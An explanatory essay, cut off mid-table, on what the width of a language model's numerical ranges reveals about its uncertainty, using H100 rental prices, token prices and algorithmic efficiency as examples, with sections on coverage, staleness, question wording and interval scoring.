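# What the width of an AI model's stated range shows about its uncertainty over fast-changing quantities

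## What a stated range claims and what could set its width

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often answer a numerical question with a range. Suppose someone asks what it costs to rent an H100, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train and run AI models, and the model answers "$2 to $4 an hour". This answer is a *stated range*, a lower and an upper figure that a model gives for an unknown quantity, whether or not the user asked for one. Its *width ratio*, the upper figure divided by the lower, is 2. The ratio lets us compare this range with one for the cost of a whole training run, whose width in dollars would be millions of times larger.

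The width of a model's stated range doesn't necessarily show how unsure the model is. The same two numbers could come from uncertainty, from old training data, or from a habit of giving prices as a round figure and its double. Anyone who has to budget on the range needs to know which of these produced it.

"$2 to $4" was a fair answer in October 2026. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised ones, both within the range. This shows little about what set the width, because a model that always doubles its lower figure would also have been right here.

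### What a 90% range asserts

A 90% range is a claim that the true value has a 90% probability of lying between the two bounds. That probability is the range's *nominal level*. A range such as "$2 to $4 an hour" has no nominal level, and the ranges that models volunteer often lack one. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasting, includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. Unprompted, the model added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million to its point forecast of 4.76 million. The lower bound assumed a decline and the upper bound assumed that the recent trend would continue. The bounds therefore described two scenarios, and the answer gave no probability that the true value would fall between them.

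A single range can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, even if it comes with a confidence level. *Calibration* is a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and a single range has no frequency because it either contains the true value or misses it. A miss doesn't prove that the model is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model misses with one in ten of its 90% ranges on average, and a hit is even weaker evidence about calibration.

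What can be right or wrong is a set of answers. *Coverage* is the share of a set of ranges that contain their true values:

coverage = (ranges with lower bound ≤ true value ≤ upper bound) ÷ (all ranges)

A calibrated model with a nominal level of 90% should have coverage near 90%, and how near depends on the number of questions. With ten questions, its ranges would still contain seven or fewer of the true answers about 7% of the time. With a hundred, they should contain 90, give or take about 3, so luck alone would very rarely produce a count in the sixties. This arithmetic assumes that the misses are independent, which they aren't for a hundred questions about compute prices on the same day, because one chip shortage can push many of the answers out of range together.

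Ranges are *overprecise* when they are too narrow to contain the truth as often as their nominal level implies. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, took the term from research on human judgement, where overprecision means unwarranted certainty about what one knows. Psychologists distinguish it from overrating one's performance and one's rank among other people. Language models can be strongly overprecise. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that nominal 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time.

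Good coverage would still not show that width means anything. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. The same can happen with ranges. Take an invented case in which a model writes a range with a width ratio of 2 for everything. On 80 slow-moving quantities it catches the truth 99% of the time, and on 20 fast-moving ones it catches it 54% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, exactly as it should be. The ranges are far too wide for the first group and far too narrow for the second, and the width of any one of them tells the reader nothing. (The interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses, picks up some of the waste.)

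### Three readings of the width

On the *knowledge reading*, a range's width reflects how much the model does not know. Its information about H100 rents is thin or contradictory, and "$2 to $4" is about as narrow a range as that information allows. This reading has some support. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models they tested wrote relatively wider ranges where their midpoints were further from the truth, though the strength of the link varied considerably between models.

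On the *staleness reading*, the range describes an earlier state of the world. A model learns from text gathered up to some date, its *training cutoff*, after which the data contains little or nothing. If H100s rented for $2 to $4 in that text, the model may be reporting old prices. *Staleness* is the error that results when the quantity has changed since. The cutoff is less definite than the single date that developers publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's real cutoff can fall up to a few months after the stated one, and that only the release date gives a firm upper limit, though developers can still add newer facts to a model's standing instructions. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge runs out, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. A range from such a model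 could mix prices from two different periods.

The *convention reading* is that width follows a way of writing, as it does when people give ranges. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that anyone who estimates under uncertainty trades accuracy against informativeness, because a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but less useful to hear. In a later paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that research on ranges should therefore consider the communication between the person who gives an estimate and the person who uses it. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give an example in an online post. If someone asks who will win a nomination, "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be accurate than "Trump", but a sensible speaker may still prefer the single name because it is more informative. Narrow human ranges might then reflect a wish to be useful rather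 than overconfidence.

A language model can learn to hedge without a motive for it. Much of how a model replies comes from *post-training*, the stage after the main training in which developers tune it on example answers and ratings so that it follows instructions and writes in a certain style. Yona and colleagues note that models rarely express doubt before this stage, because they have learned from text written with authority. Developers then teach hedging with fixed examples, which cannot adjust to what a particular model knows. The result may be a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same problem as the main weakness of stated confidence in general, which may reflect a learned style of communication.

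A model can also copy its range from a source. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants each month and, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), reports a range for H100 contract prices from the 25th to the 75th percentile. This range describes how prices differ between contracts, and by construction about half of the prices lie outside it. If a model repeats the range, a reader could easily mistake this fact about the market for a statement of the model's own uncertainty.

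These readings are compatible. The middle of "$2 to $4" might come from two-year-old text, the factor of two from habit, and a small part of the width from real gaps in the model's information. The readings can be distinguished because they predict different results when the question changes.

| What changes | Knowledge reading | Staleness reading | Convention reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity, from a well-documented one to an obscure one | The width ratio rises | The range sits near old values, and misses by more where the quantity has moved further | The width ratio stays about the same |
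| The date in the question, to well after the cutoff | The range widens as the date recedes from the data | The range hardly moves, and fits the period before the cutoff better | The centre may shift, and the width ratio does not |
| The wording, with the quantity and date held fixed | Little change, unless the new wording asks for a different nominal level | Little change | The width follows the phrasing or the requested format |

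The entries describe pure cases, and actual results will be messier. The row on dates needs particular care, because a date in the question may not affect the part of the model that determines the range. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's sense of the present both by asking it for the year and by finding where its choice of verb switched from past to present or future in phrases such as "In 1960 there". A date in the prompt changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of cases and the year implied by its verbs in 1.7%. The tests didn't involve prices, but a model told that it is December 2026 could plausibly write "as of December 2026" above a range based on 2024 prices.

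### When width counts as evidence

Width is evidence of a model's uncertainty only if it would have been different had the uncertainty been different. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong this evidence is. It is the probability of what we observed under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Multiplying our odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards.

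Here is an example with invented numbers. Before seeing the answer, we think it equally likely that a model's information about H100 rents is good or poor. We then see a wide range, meaning a width ratio of 2 or more. How much should that move us? Consider two models:

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wide range when information is poor | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a wide range when information is good | 20% | 76% |
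| Likelihood ratio of a wide range | 4 | 1.05 |
| Probability of poor information after a wide range | 80% | 51% |
| Probability of poor information after a narrow range | 20% | 45% |

Both models give a wide range four times out of five when they have little information about a quantity, so both would look suitably cautious on an obscure question. A wide range from Model A is useful evidence of uncertainty, but one from Model B is almost no evidence, because Model B gives wide ranges nearly as often when it has good information. The models differ only in the second row, which a person can't see from a single answer. Filling in that row requires asking the model about quantities it has good information about and checking whether the ranges narrow.

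The same reasoning limits what a range's width can show about a price that moves. The two hypotheses here are that the H100 price has jumped since the training cutoff and that it has not. A model without a search tool has the same training data in either case, so it is equally likely to state any given range, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The width can't show whether the price jumped, but it could still reflect how much the price varied before the cutoff, which helps in judging the risk of a jump.

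The limited evidence fits this. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures of uncertainty could identify facts that had changed after a model's cutoff. Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector trained on the models' internal activations specifically to find such facts scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the models may contain some information about which facts are likely to be outdated that their expressed confidence leaves out. The models were small, and the facts concerned office-holders, coaches, chairs and owners. Whether the same holds for the width of a price range is an open question.

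### Honest about its own date, wrong today

A stated range can be honest in two senses. It can match the world, meaning that the truth falls inside it as often as its nominal level implies. Or it can match the model's internal state, meaning that it is wide when the model is internally uncertain and narrow when the model has a settled answer. Yona and colleagues make this distinction for hedging in general and call the second kind *faithful* uncertainty. On their account, a model that faithfully expresses confidence would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not that answer is true. If the answer is false, the model has made an honest mistake.

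For a slow-moving quantity, the two senses usually agree if the model learned the value correctly. For a fast-moving quantity, they can diverge. A model whose data ends in October 2025 might give "$1.50 to $2.00" an hour for a one-year H100 contract. SemiAnalysis put that price at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. The model did not change in those five months, so its range was as faithful in March as in October, even though it no longer contained the price.

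A range that allowed for change might still have missed the later price. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the market before late 2025 expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived. A model that took those forecasts seriously would have extended its range downward, but the price rose. This *drift*, the movement of the true value, can also matter over periods shorter than five months. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the hourly H100 rent on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a single month, an increase of 22%.

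The inward sense of honesty has content only if a model's internal state can be measured, and for numbers it partly can be. One way is to ask the model the same question many times and record how much the answers vary. This *sampled spread* measures uncertainty without the model having to put it into words, unlike the *stated* uncertainty in the range it writes. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave a model, mainly Llama-2-7B, series of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained a small predictor to estimate the spread of those continuations from the model's internal activations alone, before it had produced a digit. The estimates tracked the sampled spread closely. So at least when a model continues a series, it has a definite internal uncertainty that a stated range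 can match or fail to match. Recalling a rental price is a different task, and the result may not carry over.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that four models reported with the confidence implied by the probabilities they gave to their answers. The correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so either measure accounts for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation in the other. The reported confidence was the poorer guide to whether an answer was right, but it gave some information that the probabilities didn't about when a model would decline to answer.

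## Fixing the quantity, the date and the question

A range can be judged right or wrong only if the question has one true answer, and "the price of an H100" can refer to several prices. In October 2026, a model's answer of "$3 to $4" would have contained the advertised price ($3.53) but not the price of completed rentals ($2.74). To judge whether the range was too narrow, a reader would first need to know which price the question was about.

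Rents are the easiest of the fast-moving quantities to settle. The price of AI output at a fixed quality is harder, and the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is harder still because it has no market price.

### The hourly rent of an H100

Providers rent out H100s on different terms. An *on-demand* customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time, while a *reserved* customer commits for months or years. *Interruptible* rental lets the provider take the chip back at short notice. Providers include *hyperscalers*, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and *neoclouds*, smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

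Anyone who publishes a price has to choose among these. S&P Global, a financial data company, launched a daily series, Platts US GPU Compute, on 1 December 2026. According to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, it consists of 16 prices: on-demand and interruptible prices for four Nvidia chips, each given in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million output tokens. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026) describes a series that puts more detail in each price's name. "SMM-H100-80G-WholeServer-OnDemand-Singapore-Retail" specifies the chip, its memory, the hardware form, the commitment, the country and the kind of price. The same server in Malaysia has a separate entry.

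These details affect the price a lot, and the length of the commitment may matter most. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) compares what buyers of AI computing pay per megawatt of data-centre capacity per year. They pay about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. The deals also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean estimate of the discount for a longer commitment on an H100, but a two- to fourfold difference is large enough that a question about price should specify the contract length.

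The type of seller makes a smaller difference. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* has a worked example of 4,096 GPUs over three years. Assuming a 720-hour month, the rent comes to about $1.84 per GPU-hour at a highly rated ("gold-tier") provider, $2.00 at a "silver-tier" one and $2.18 at a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler's rent is 18% higher than the gold-tier provider's, and the gap grows to 26% once the calculator adds support, setup, and work lost to hardware failures, among other charges. A question about "cost" could therefore mean either the rent or the total.

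With that in mind, here are dated figures for 2025 and 2026:

| Date | H100, per hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly rent on the Ornn platform | Jeong |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly rent on the Ornn platform | Jeong |
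| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand price, provisional | EconoTimes |

Measured consistently, the contract price rose 38% in five months and Ornn's price rose 22% in one month. The table also shows the price nearly doubling, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $3.28 in September 2026, but some of that rise may come from switching measures, because the first figure is for one-year contracts and the second is a platform's hourly rent.

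Ornn's price on 7 September was $3.28. EconoTimes reported that the index of completed neocloud rentals was 4.6% higher on 16 October than 30 days earlier, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September. The market may have fallen by a fifth in nine days, or the two numbers may measure different things. A range of "$2.50 to $3" for September would contain the second price but not the first.

Most people in the market had not expected the price to rise, and the rise hasn't been steady. Jeong noted that the price moved between the mid-$2 range and the $3 range over the 30 days to early September. Late in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A question that gives only a year, or even a month, can therefore have several right answers.

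The measurements have errors of their own. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to high-volume deals and adjusts unusually large deviations, so its level depends partly on those rules. The advertised median covers 36 listings from 34 providers and only part of the week, so a few late listings could change it. If a model's upper bound falls three cents below a provisional median, the miss is weak evidence against the model's range.

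### A million tokens at a fixed level of capability

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge per million tokens. The price of one model's tokens appears on a price list. The price at a fixed level of capability is the lowest price at which anyone sells output of a given quality. It falls whenever a cheaper model reaches that quality, even if no provider changes a listed price.

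Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that the price of AI for a given level of performance has fallen faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. An out-of-date range for token prices will therefore usually be too high, whereas nobody could have predicted whether an old range for H100 rents would be too high or too low.

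How fast the price falls depends on the level one picks, and on the scale that defines the level. One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, before the later stage of reinforcement learning. Another is an index that merges many benchmarks. The two can disagree badly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives both for three OpenAI models:

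| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

These three models have practically the same capability when measured by loss, so the cheapest sets the price for that level, but the index puts them at three levels, each with its own price. The question "What does GPT-4o-level output cost?" therefore has no single answer until someone chooses a scale. The index is the better choice for most buyers, since they pay for what the finished model can do.

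An average of current prices can't replace the price of a fixed level of capability. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* is a daily blended price per million tokens across providers of frontier models and of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. It is useful for following the market, but it can rise because an expensive new model was added, even in a month when every fixed level of capability got cheaper.

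The price a seller charges for tokens also differs from the cost of producing them. Chitral Patil, an engineer at the insurer GEICO, measured the production cost in about a hundred benchmark runs. *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* reports costs of $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens on identical H100 hardware, depending on the model and the load. Much of that gap came from idle time, because a rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or not. A nearly idle GPU produced tokens at up to 36 times the cost of a busy one. At 1 to 10 requests a second, a level Patil considers realistic for a company's internal use, tokens still cost 2.5 to 24 times as much as on a busy GPU.

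Suppose someone who plans to host a model asks an AI model what a million tokens cost, without saying which model they will host or how many people will use it. An answer of "$0.20 to $15" is about right, even though its width ratio of 75 looks like near-total ignorance.

### The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. The usual measure is the factor by which the necessary *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, falls in a year. At a gain of 6× a year, a result that took 6 million operations last year takes 1 million now.

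No one can read this number off an instrument. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it in two stages. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they related capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains by adding only compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k).

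Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in recipe. Three families from Meta, each with four models, met this requirement and gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The gain is therefore exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6× a year.

The weak point is k, because it sits inside an exponent. With b still rising by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a gain of 4.4× and a k of 0.12 gives about 12×. Those are the highest and lowest values among the three families. Ho and colleagues also fitted the rise in b separately for each family's k, which spreads the results further:

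| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, models with the highest capability | Yearly gain, models with the best algorithms (highest b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Central estimate | 0.168 | about 6× (1 to 50) | about 9× (3 to 40) |

The two right-hand columns give answers to slightly different questions, so a person who asks for "the rate of algorithmic progress" could reasonably get 6 or 9 in reply.

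Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to leave them out. They also had to assume that k is the same at every scale of compute and lacked the data to test this in detail. I would not put much weight on the difference between 6 and 9.

Each family's range is a 95% confidence interval, but the overall range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest of the three lower bounds to the highest of the three upper bounds. The overall range fairly reflects how uncertain the estimate remains given the data, and it has no nominal confidence level. A language model that repeated "1× to 50×" as its 90% range would be adding a probability that isn't in its source.

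The estimate also describes the years up to late 2025, and the rate may have changed since. 机器之心 reports a November 2026 analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, while the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no acceleration of that size. More compute could account for some of the faster fall, so this isn't a measurement of efficiency, but it suggests that a figure for 2026 would depend heavily on which measure of capability one used. The acceleration could reverse, though it seems very unlikely that algorithms would get worse.

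### Errors in the public record

So far the trouble has been that several correct values compete. Sometimes the public has only a wrong one.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

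Vladimir Nesov explained the reasoning behind one such estimate in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov recalled having guessed that the original training of Claude Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov made two changes that together lowered the guess by a factor of about four. Nesov now assumed that the training run used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit. An H100 can do about twice as many operations in the same time with 8-bit arithmetic. The number format therefore accounted for half of the correction on a logarithmic scale, and a question about training compute that doesn't specify the format leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of about two.

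The disclosure covers "most" models without identifying them, and Nesov thinks it is consistent with the largest ones having used more than 10^26. The revised figure for Opus is also a guess.

A model whose training data contains several public estimates near 3 × 10^26 might answer "2 to 4 × 10^26". The range is narrow because the estimates agree, and they may agree because they rest on the same assumptions. If the true figure was below 10^26, the range misses it even though it accurately reflects the public estimates.

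None of the three readings of a range's width quite fits this case. The width needn't have come from habit, and the model had no sign that it lacked information. The case looks most like staleness, because a model with a later training cutoff could have the disclosure in its training data and answer correctly. But the compute used in a finished training run doesn't change, and only public knowledge of it did. A tester comparing an older model with a newer one could easily blame the older model's miss on drift.

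The remedy is to record how each true value was obtained. A disclosed figure or an index of completed sales can serve as a true value, with its measurement error noted. An outsider's estimate is not a true value even if it is widely repeated, so questions that depend on one belong in a separate group or outside the test.

The best-documented dollar figure is often for a different quantity from the one in question. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. That total includes the chips used to answer customers' questions. The cost of training one model is a different number and much less certain.

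### Spread among sellers and uncertainty about the average

Even with the quantity and the date fixed, "$2 to $5" can mean two things. It can describe the spread of prices, with some sellers charging $2 and others $5. Or it can describe uncertainty about one number, such as the average price, which the speaker thinks is between $2 and $5.

Published ranges can describe variation among actual values or uncertainty about a single value. Shanghai Metals Market states that its low and high figures reflect the distribution of retail prices in the market, so they would differ even if everyone knew every price exactly. Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 is for one unknown rate, and better data would narrow it.

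An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose we collect 36 advertised H100 prices at random, with an average of $3.50 and a standard deviation of $0.90, and suppose the prices follow a bell curve. About 90% of sellers then charge within 1.645 standard deviations of the average:

$3.50 ± 1.645 × $0.90 = $2.02 to $4.98

The uncertainty about the market's average is smaller, because errors partly cancel over 36 prices. We divide the standard deviation by the square root of 36, which gives $0.15:

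$3.50 ± 1.645 × $0.15 = $3.25 to $3.75

The first range has a width ratio of about 2.5 and the second of about 1.15. Collecting 3,600 prices would shrink the second range to a few cents on either side but would not change the first.

Confusing the range for individual sellers' prices with the range for the average price makes a test misleading. If the model gives a 90% range for sellers' prices and we check it against the average, the range will contain the average almost every time, and the model will look far too cautious. If the model gives a 90% range for the average and we check it against the price of one randomly chosen seller, the range will contain that price only about 22% of the time. The model will look severely overprecise, although its range was exactly right for the question it answered.

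The narrow range, which comes from dividing by the square root of 36, accounts only for chance in which sellers we picked. It doesn't account for advertised prices being higher than what customers pay. In October 2026, the gap between the advertised median and the index of completed rentals was 29%. A model with information about gaps like this should give a wider range for "the average price" than the arithmetic suggests, unless the question specifies the measure.

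Real prices also tend to be lopsided, with a few sellers charging far more than the rest, which is a reason to ask for percentiles rather than a figure "plus or minus" some amount.

### Wording the question

A question that someone can score needs more words than people normally use. Here are two ways of asking about the same chip:

| Bad wording | Good wording |
|---|---|
| How much does an H100 cost these days? Give me a range. | What was the US market price of on-demand rental of one Nvidia H100 SXM on 4 December 2026, in US dollars per GPU-hour, as assessed by Platts US GPU Compute? Give three numbers: a lower bound with a 5% chance that the price was below it, a median, and an upper bound with a 5% chance that the price was above it. The range should express your uncertainty about this one price and not the differences between sellers. Do not use web search. |

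The bad wording could refer to buying the chip, which costs thousands of times more than renting it for an hour. It also leaves the seller, the contract and the date unspecified, so a marker could count any range as right or wrong depending on which price they compare it with.

In the good wording, the *unit* rules out a figure for a whole server, which typically holds eight GPUs. The *as-of date* is a single day because rents have moved by more than a fifth in a month. The date also lets a tester compare the range with the price on earlier days. Naming the price series that will settle the question prevents a dispute later. The publisher may revise its figures, so the tester should decide beforehand whether the first or the final one counts.

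The two 5% tails set the *nominal level* at 90% and split the remaining 10% evenly. A request for only "a 90% range" would allow a lower bound of zero, with the whole 10% above the upper bound. Whether a model adjusts the width of its range to the stated level needs testing, but without a stated level there is nothing to compare its coverage with.

Asking for the median as well as the range is useful because the endpoints alone don't determine it. The arithmetic midpoint of $2 to $4 is $3.00, and the geometric midpoint is about $2.83, but the model's median could be $2.20. In that case, most of its uncertainty is about how much higher the price might be. The median also helps to distinguish a range in the wrong place from a range of the wrong width, which need different corrections.

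Without search, a model's range comes from what it learned in training. With search, the model may find the price itself, and the remaining width then reflects things like conflicting sources or an uncertain date. Both settings are worth testing, but the tester should not pool the results, because the width reflects different things in each. When search is on, the tester should keep a list of the pages the model opened.

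The same template works for token prices once the question fixes the level of capability. A tester could ask, "On 4 December 2026, what was the lowest list price, in US dollars per million output tokens, of any publicly available model that had scored at least 80% on this benchmark?" The tester has to name the benchmark and its version, and say whose scores count. The question is clumsy, but two people who looked up the answer would probably find the same price.

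The template requires a true value, and algorithmic efficiency has no measured one. A tester can ask for the central estimate in a named paper, but this mostly tests recall of the paper. The tester can instead ask about the world ("By what factor did the compute needed for a fixed capability fall during 2025?") and use the answers only to compare widths. I think the second option is more useful. A range of 5× to 7× implies much more certainty than the researchers who estimated this quantity have, and we can tell that without knowing the true rate.

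## Scoring a range against the true value

Once each question has a dated true value, the simplest test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. But a model can reach any coverage without having useful information. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value, and a range from one cent to $10,000 an hour would do the same for GPU rents. A model could reach exactly 90% by giving that range for nine questions in ten and a range too narrow to contain the true value for the tenth.

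Adding the average width to the report card doesn't fix this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a quantity whose next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict. They then compared three methods of setting 95% ranges, with 100,000 forecasts each:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
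|---|---|---|---|
| Range follows the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Range set to minimise average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage can't separate the three methods. The method with the narrowest ranges had a low average width because its range shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict, which is when the range should have been widest. The fixed-range method is a pure case of the convention reading, yet its coverage was good. Only the interval score put the first method ahead.

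### Width plus a charge for missing

The *interval score*, which goes back to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), adds a range's width to a charge for missing the true value:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer bound, if it lies outside)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the probability that the range leaves out, so 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front, so in their paper higher is better.)

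Suppose two models give 90% ranges for an H100's hourly rent. Range A is $2.00 to $2.60 and range B is $1.50 to $4.00. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 20 points for each dollar by which a range misses the true rent.

| True rent | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 0.60 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.60 | 2.50 |
| $2.30 | 0.60 | 2.50 |

When both ranges contain the rent, A scores better because it is narrower. When the rent is $3.00, A gets a large penalty because its upper bound is 40 cents too low. The two ranges tie when the rent is 9.5 cents above A's upper bound, or about $2.70.

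A single question is weak evidence of which model is better. If the rent were $3.00 on some days and inside A's range on all the others, A would have the lower (better) average score as long as the $3.00 days made up less than about 24% of the total. A model with coverage of 80% can therefore score better than one whose ranges always contain the true value. This is reasonable, since B's ranges are very wide, but a good score doesn't show that a model's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, so a tester should report coverage as well.

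The choice of price series also matters more for the score than for coverage. Range A misses both October 2026 prices, so its coverage is the same with either, but its score is 3.40 against the completed-rental price of $2.74 and 19.20 against the advertised price of $3.53.

The penalty for missing rises with the nominal level, from 10 points per dollar for an 80% range to 20 for a 90% range and 200 for a 99% range, so scores at different levels aren't comparable. *FinBench* (2026), a test of AI forecasts of financial returns, uses 80% ranges and calls the two faults that the score penalises "cowardice" and "recklessness". If a model gives a range without a nominal level, the scorer has to assign one to get a value for α.

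A score of 2.50 means little until it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions. For H100 rents, the rule could take the last price published before the training cutoff and set a range around it based on how much the price typically moved in the past. If the model scores no better than this rule, its ranges are no more useful than the rule's.

### Why the best range leaves out 5% on each side

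Suppose a model's uncertainty about a price is a probability distribution, and write F(x) for the probability that the price is x or less. Which range has the lowest expected score? Raising either bound slightly should neither help nor hurt at the best position, which gives one line for each bound:

lower bound: −1 + (2 ÷ α) × F(l) = 0, so F(l) = α ÷ 2

upper bound: 1 − (2 ÷ α) × (1 − F(u)) = 0, so F(u) = 1 − α ÷ 2

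Raising the lower bound of a 90% range by a cent always narrows the range by a cent, but adds 20 cents to the penalty whenever the price is below the bound. These effects balance on average when the price has a 5% chance of being below the bound, so that is the best place to set it. By the same reasoning, the best upper bound has a 5% chance of the price being above it.

A score is *proper* if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting anything other than their actual probabilities. In a report whose journal version appeared in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery proved that the interval score is proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed proper scores into a systematic way of judging forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

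Properness matters even though a chatbot may have no stake in its score, because people use scores to choose models, prompts and corrections. Gneiting and Raftery show how badly an improper score can mislead them. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather simulation. The runs differed less from one another than from the actual weather, so a forecaster needed to multiply their spread by some factor. Four proper scores for whole distributions put the best factor between 1.62 and 2.41. An improper score that sounds sensible, the probability that the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the truth, put it at 0.02. Anyone who used that score would have concluded that the forecasts needed almost no uncertainty.

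In the same data, the 90% ranges got their best interval score when widened by a factor of 1.72, but they reached 90% coverage only at 2.11. This is probably because the spread of five runs was an imperfect guide to how uncertain each forecast was, so a factor large enough to fix the ranges that were far too narrow made many others too wide. Because the interval score is proper, the right range for each forecast scores best, but applying a single factor to all forecasts may not produce those ranges.

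The interval score also fits only one kind of 90% range, the kind with 5% on each side. Suppose a chip delivery will be late by an uncertain number of weeks, with an average of ten, and that short delays are likelier than long ones (an exponential distribution). Two ranges contain the true delay 90% of the time:

| Range | Width | Chance below | Chance above | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
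| 0.5 to 30.0 weeks | 29.4 | 5% | 5% | 39.7 |
| 0 to 23.0 weeks | 23.0 | 0% | 10% | 43.0 |

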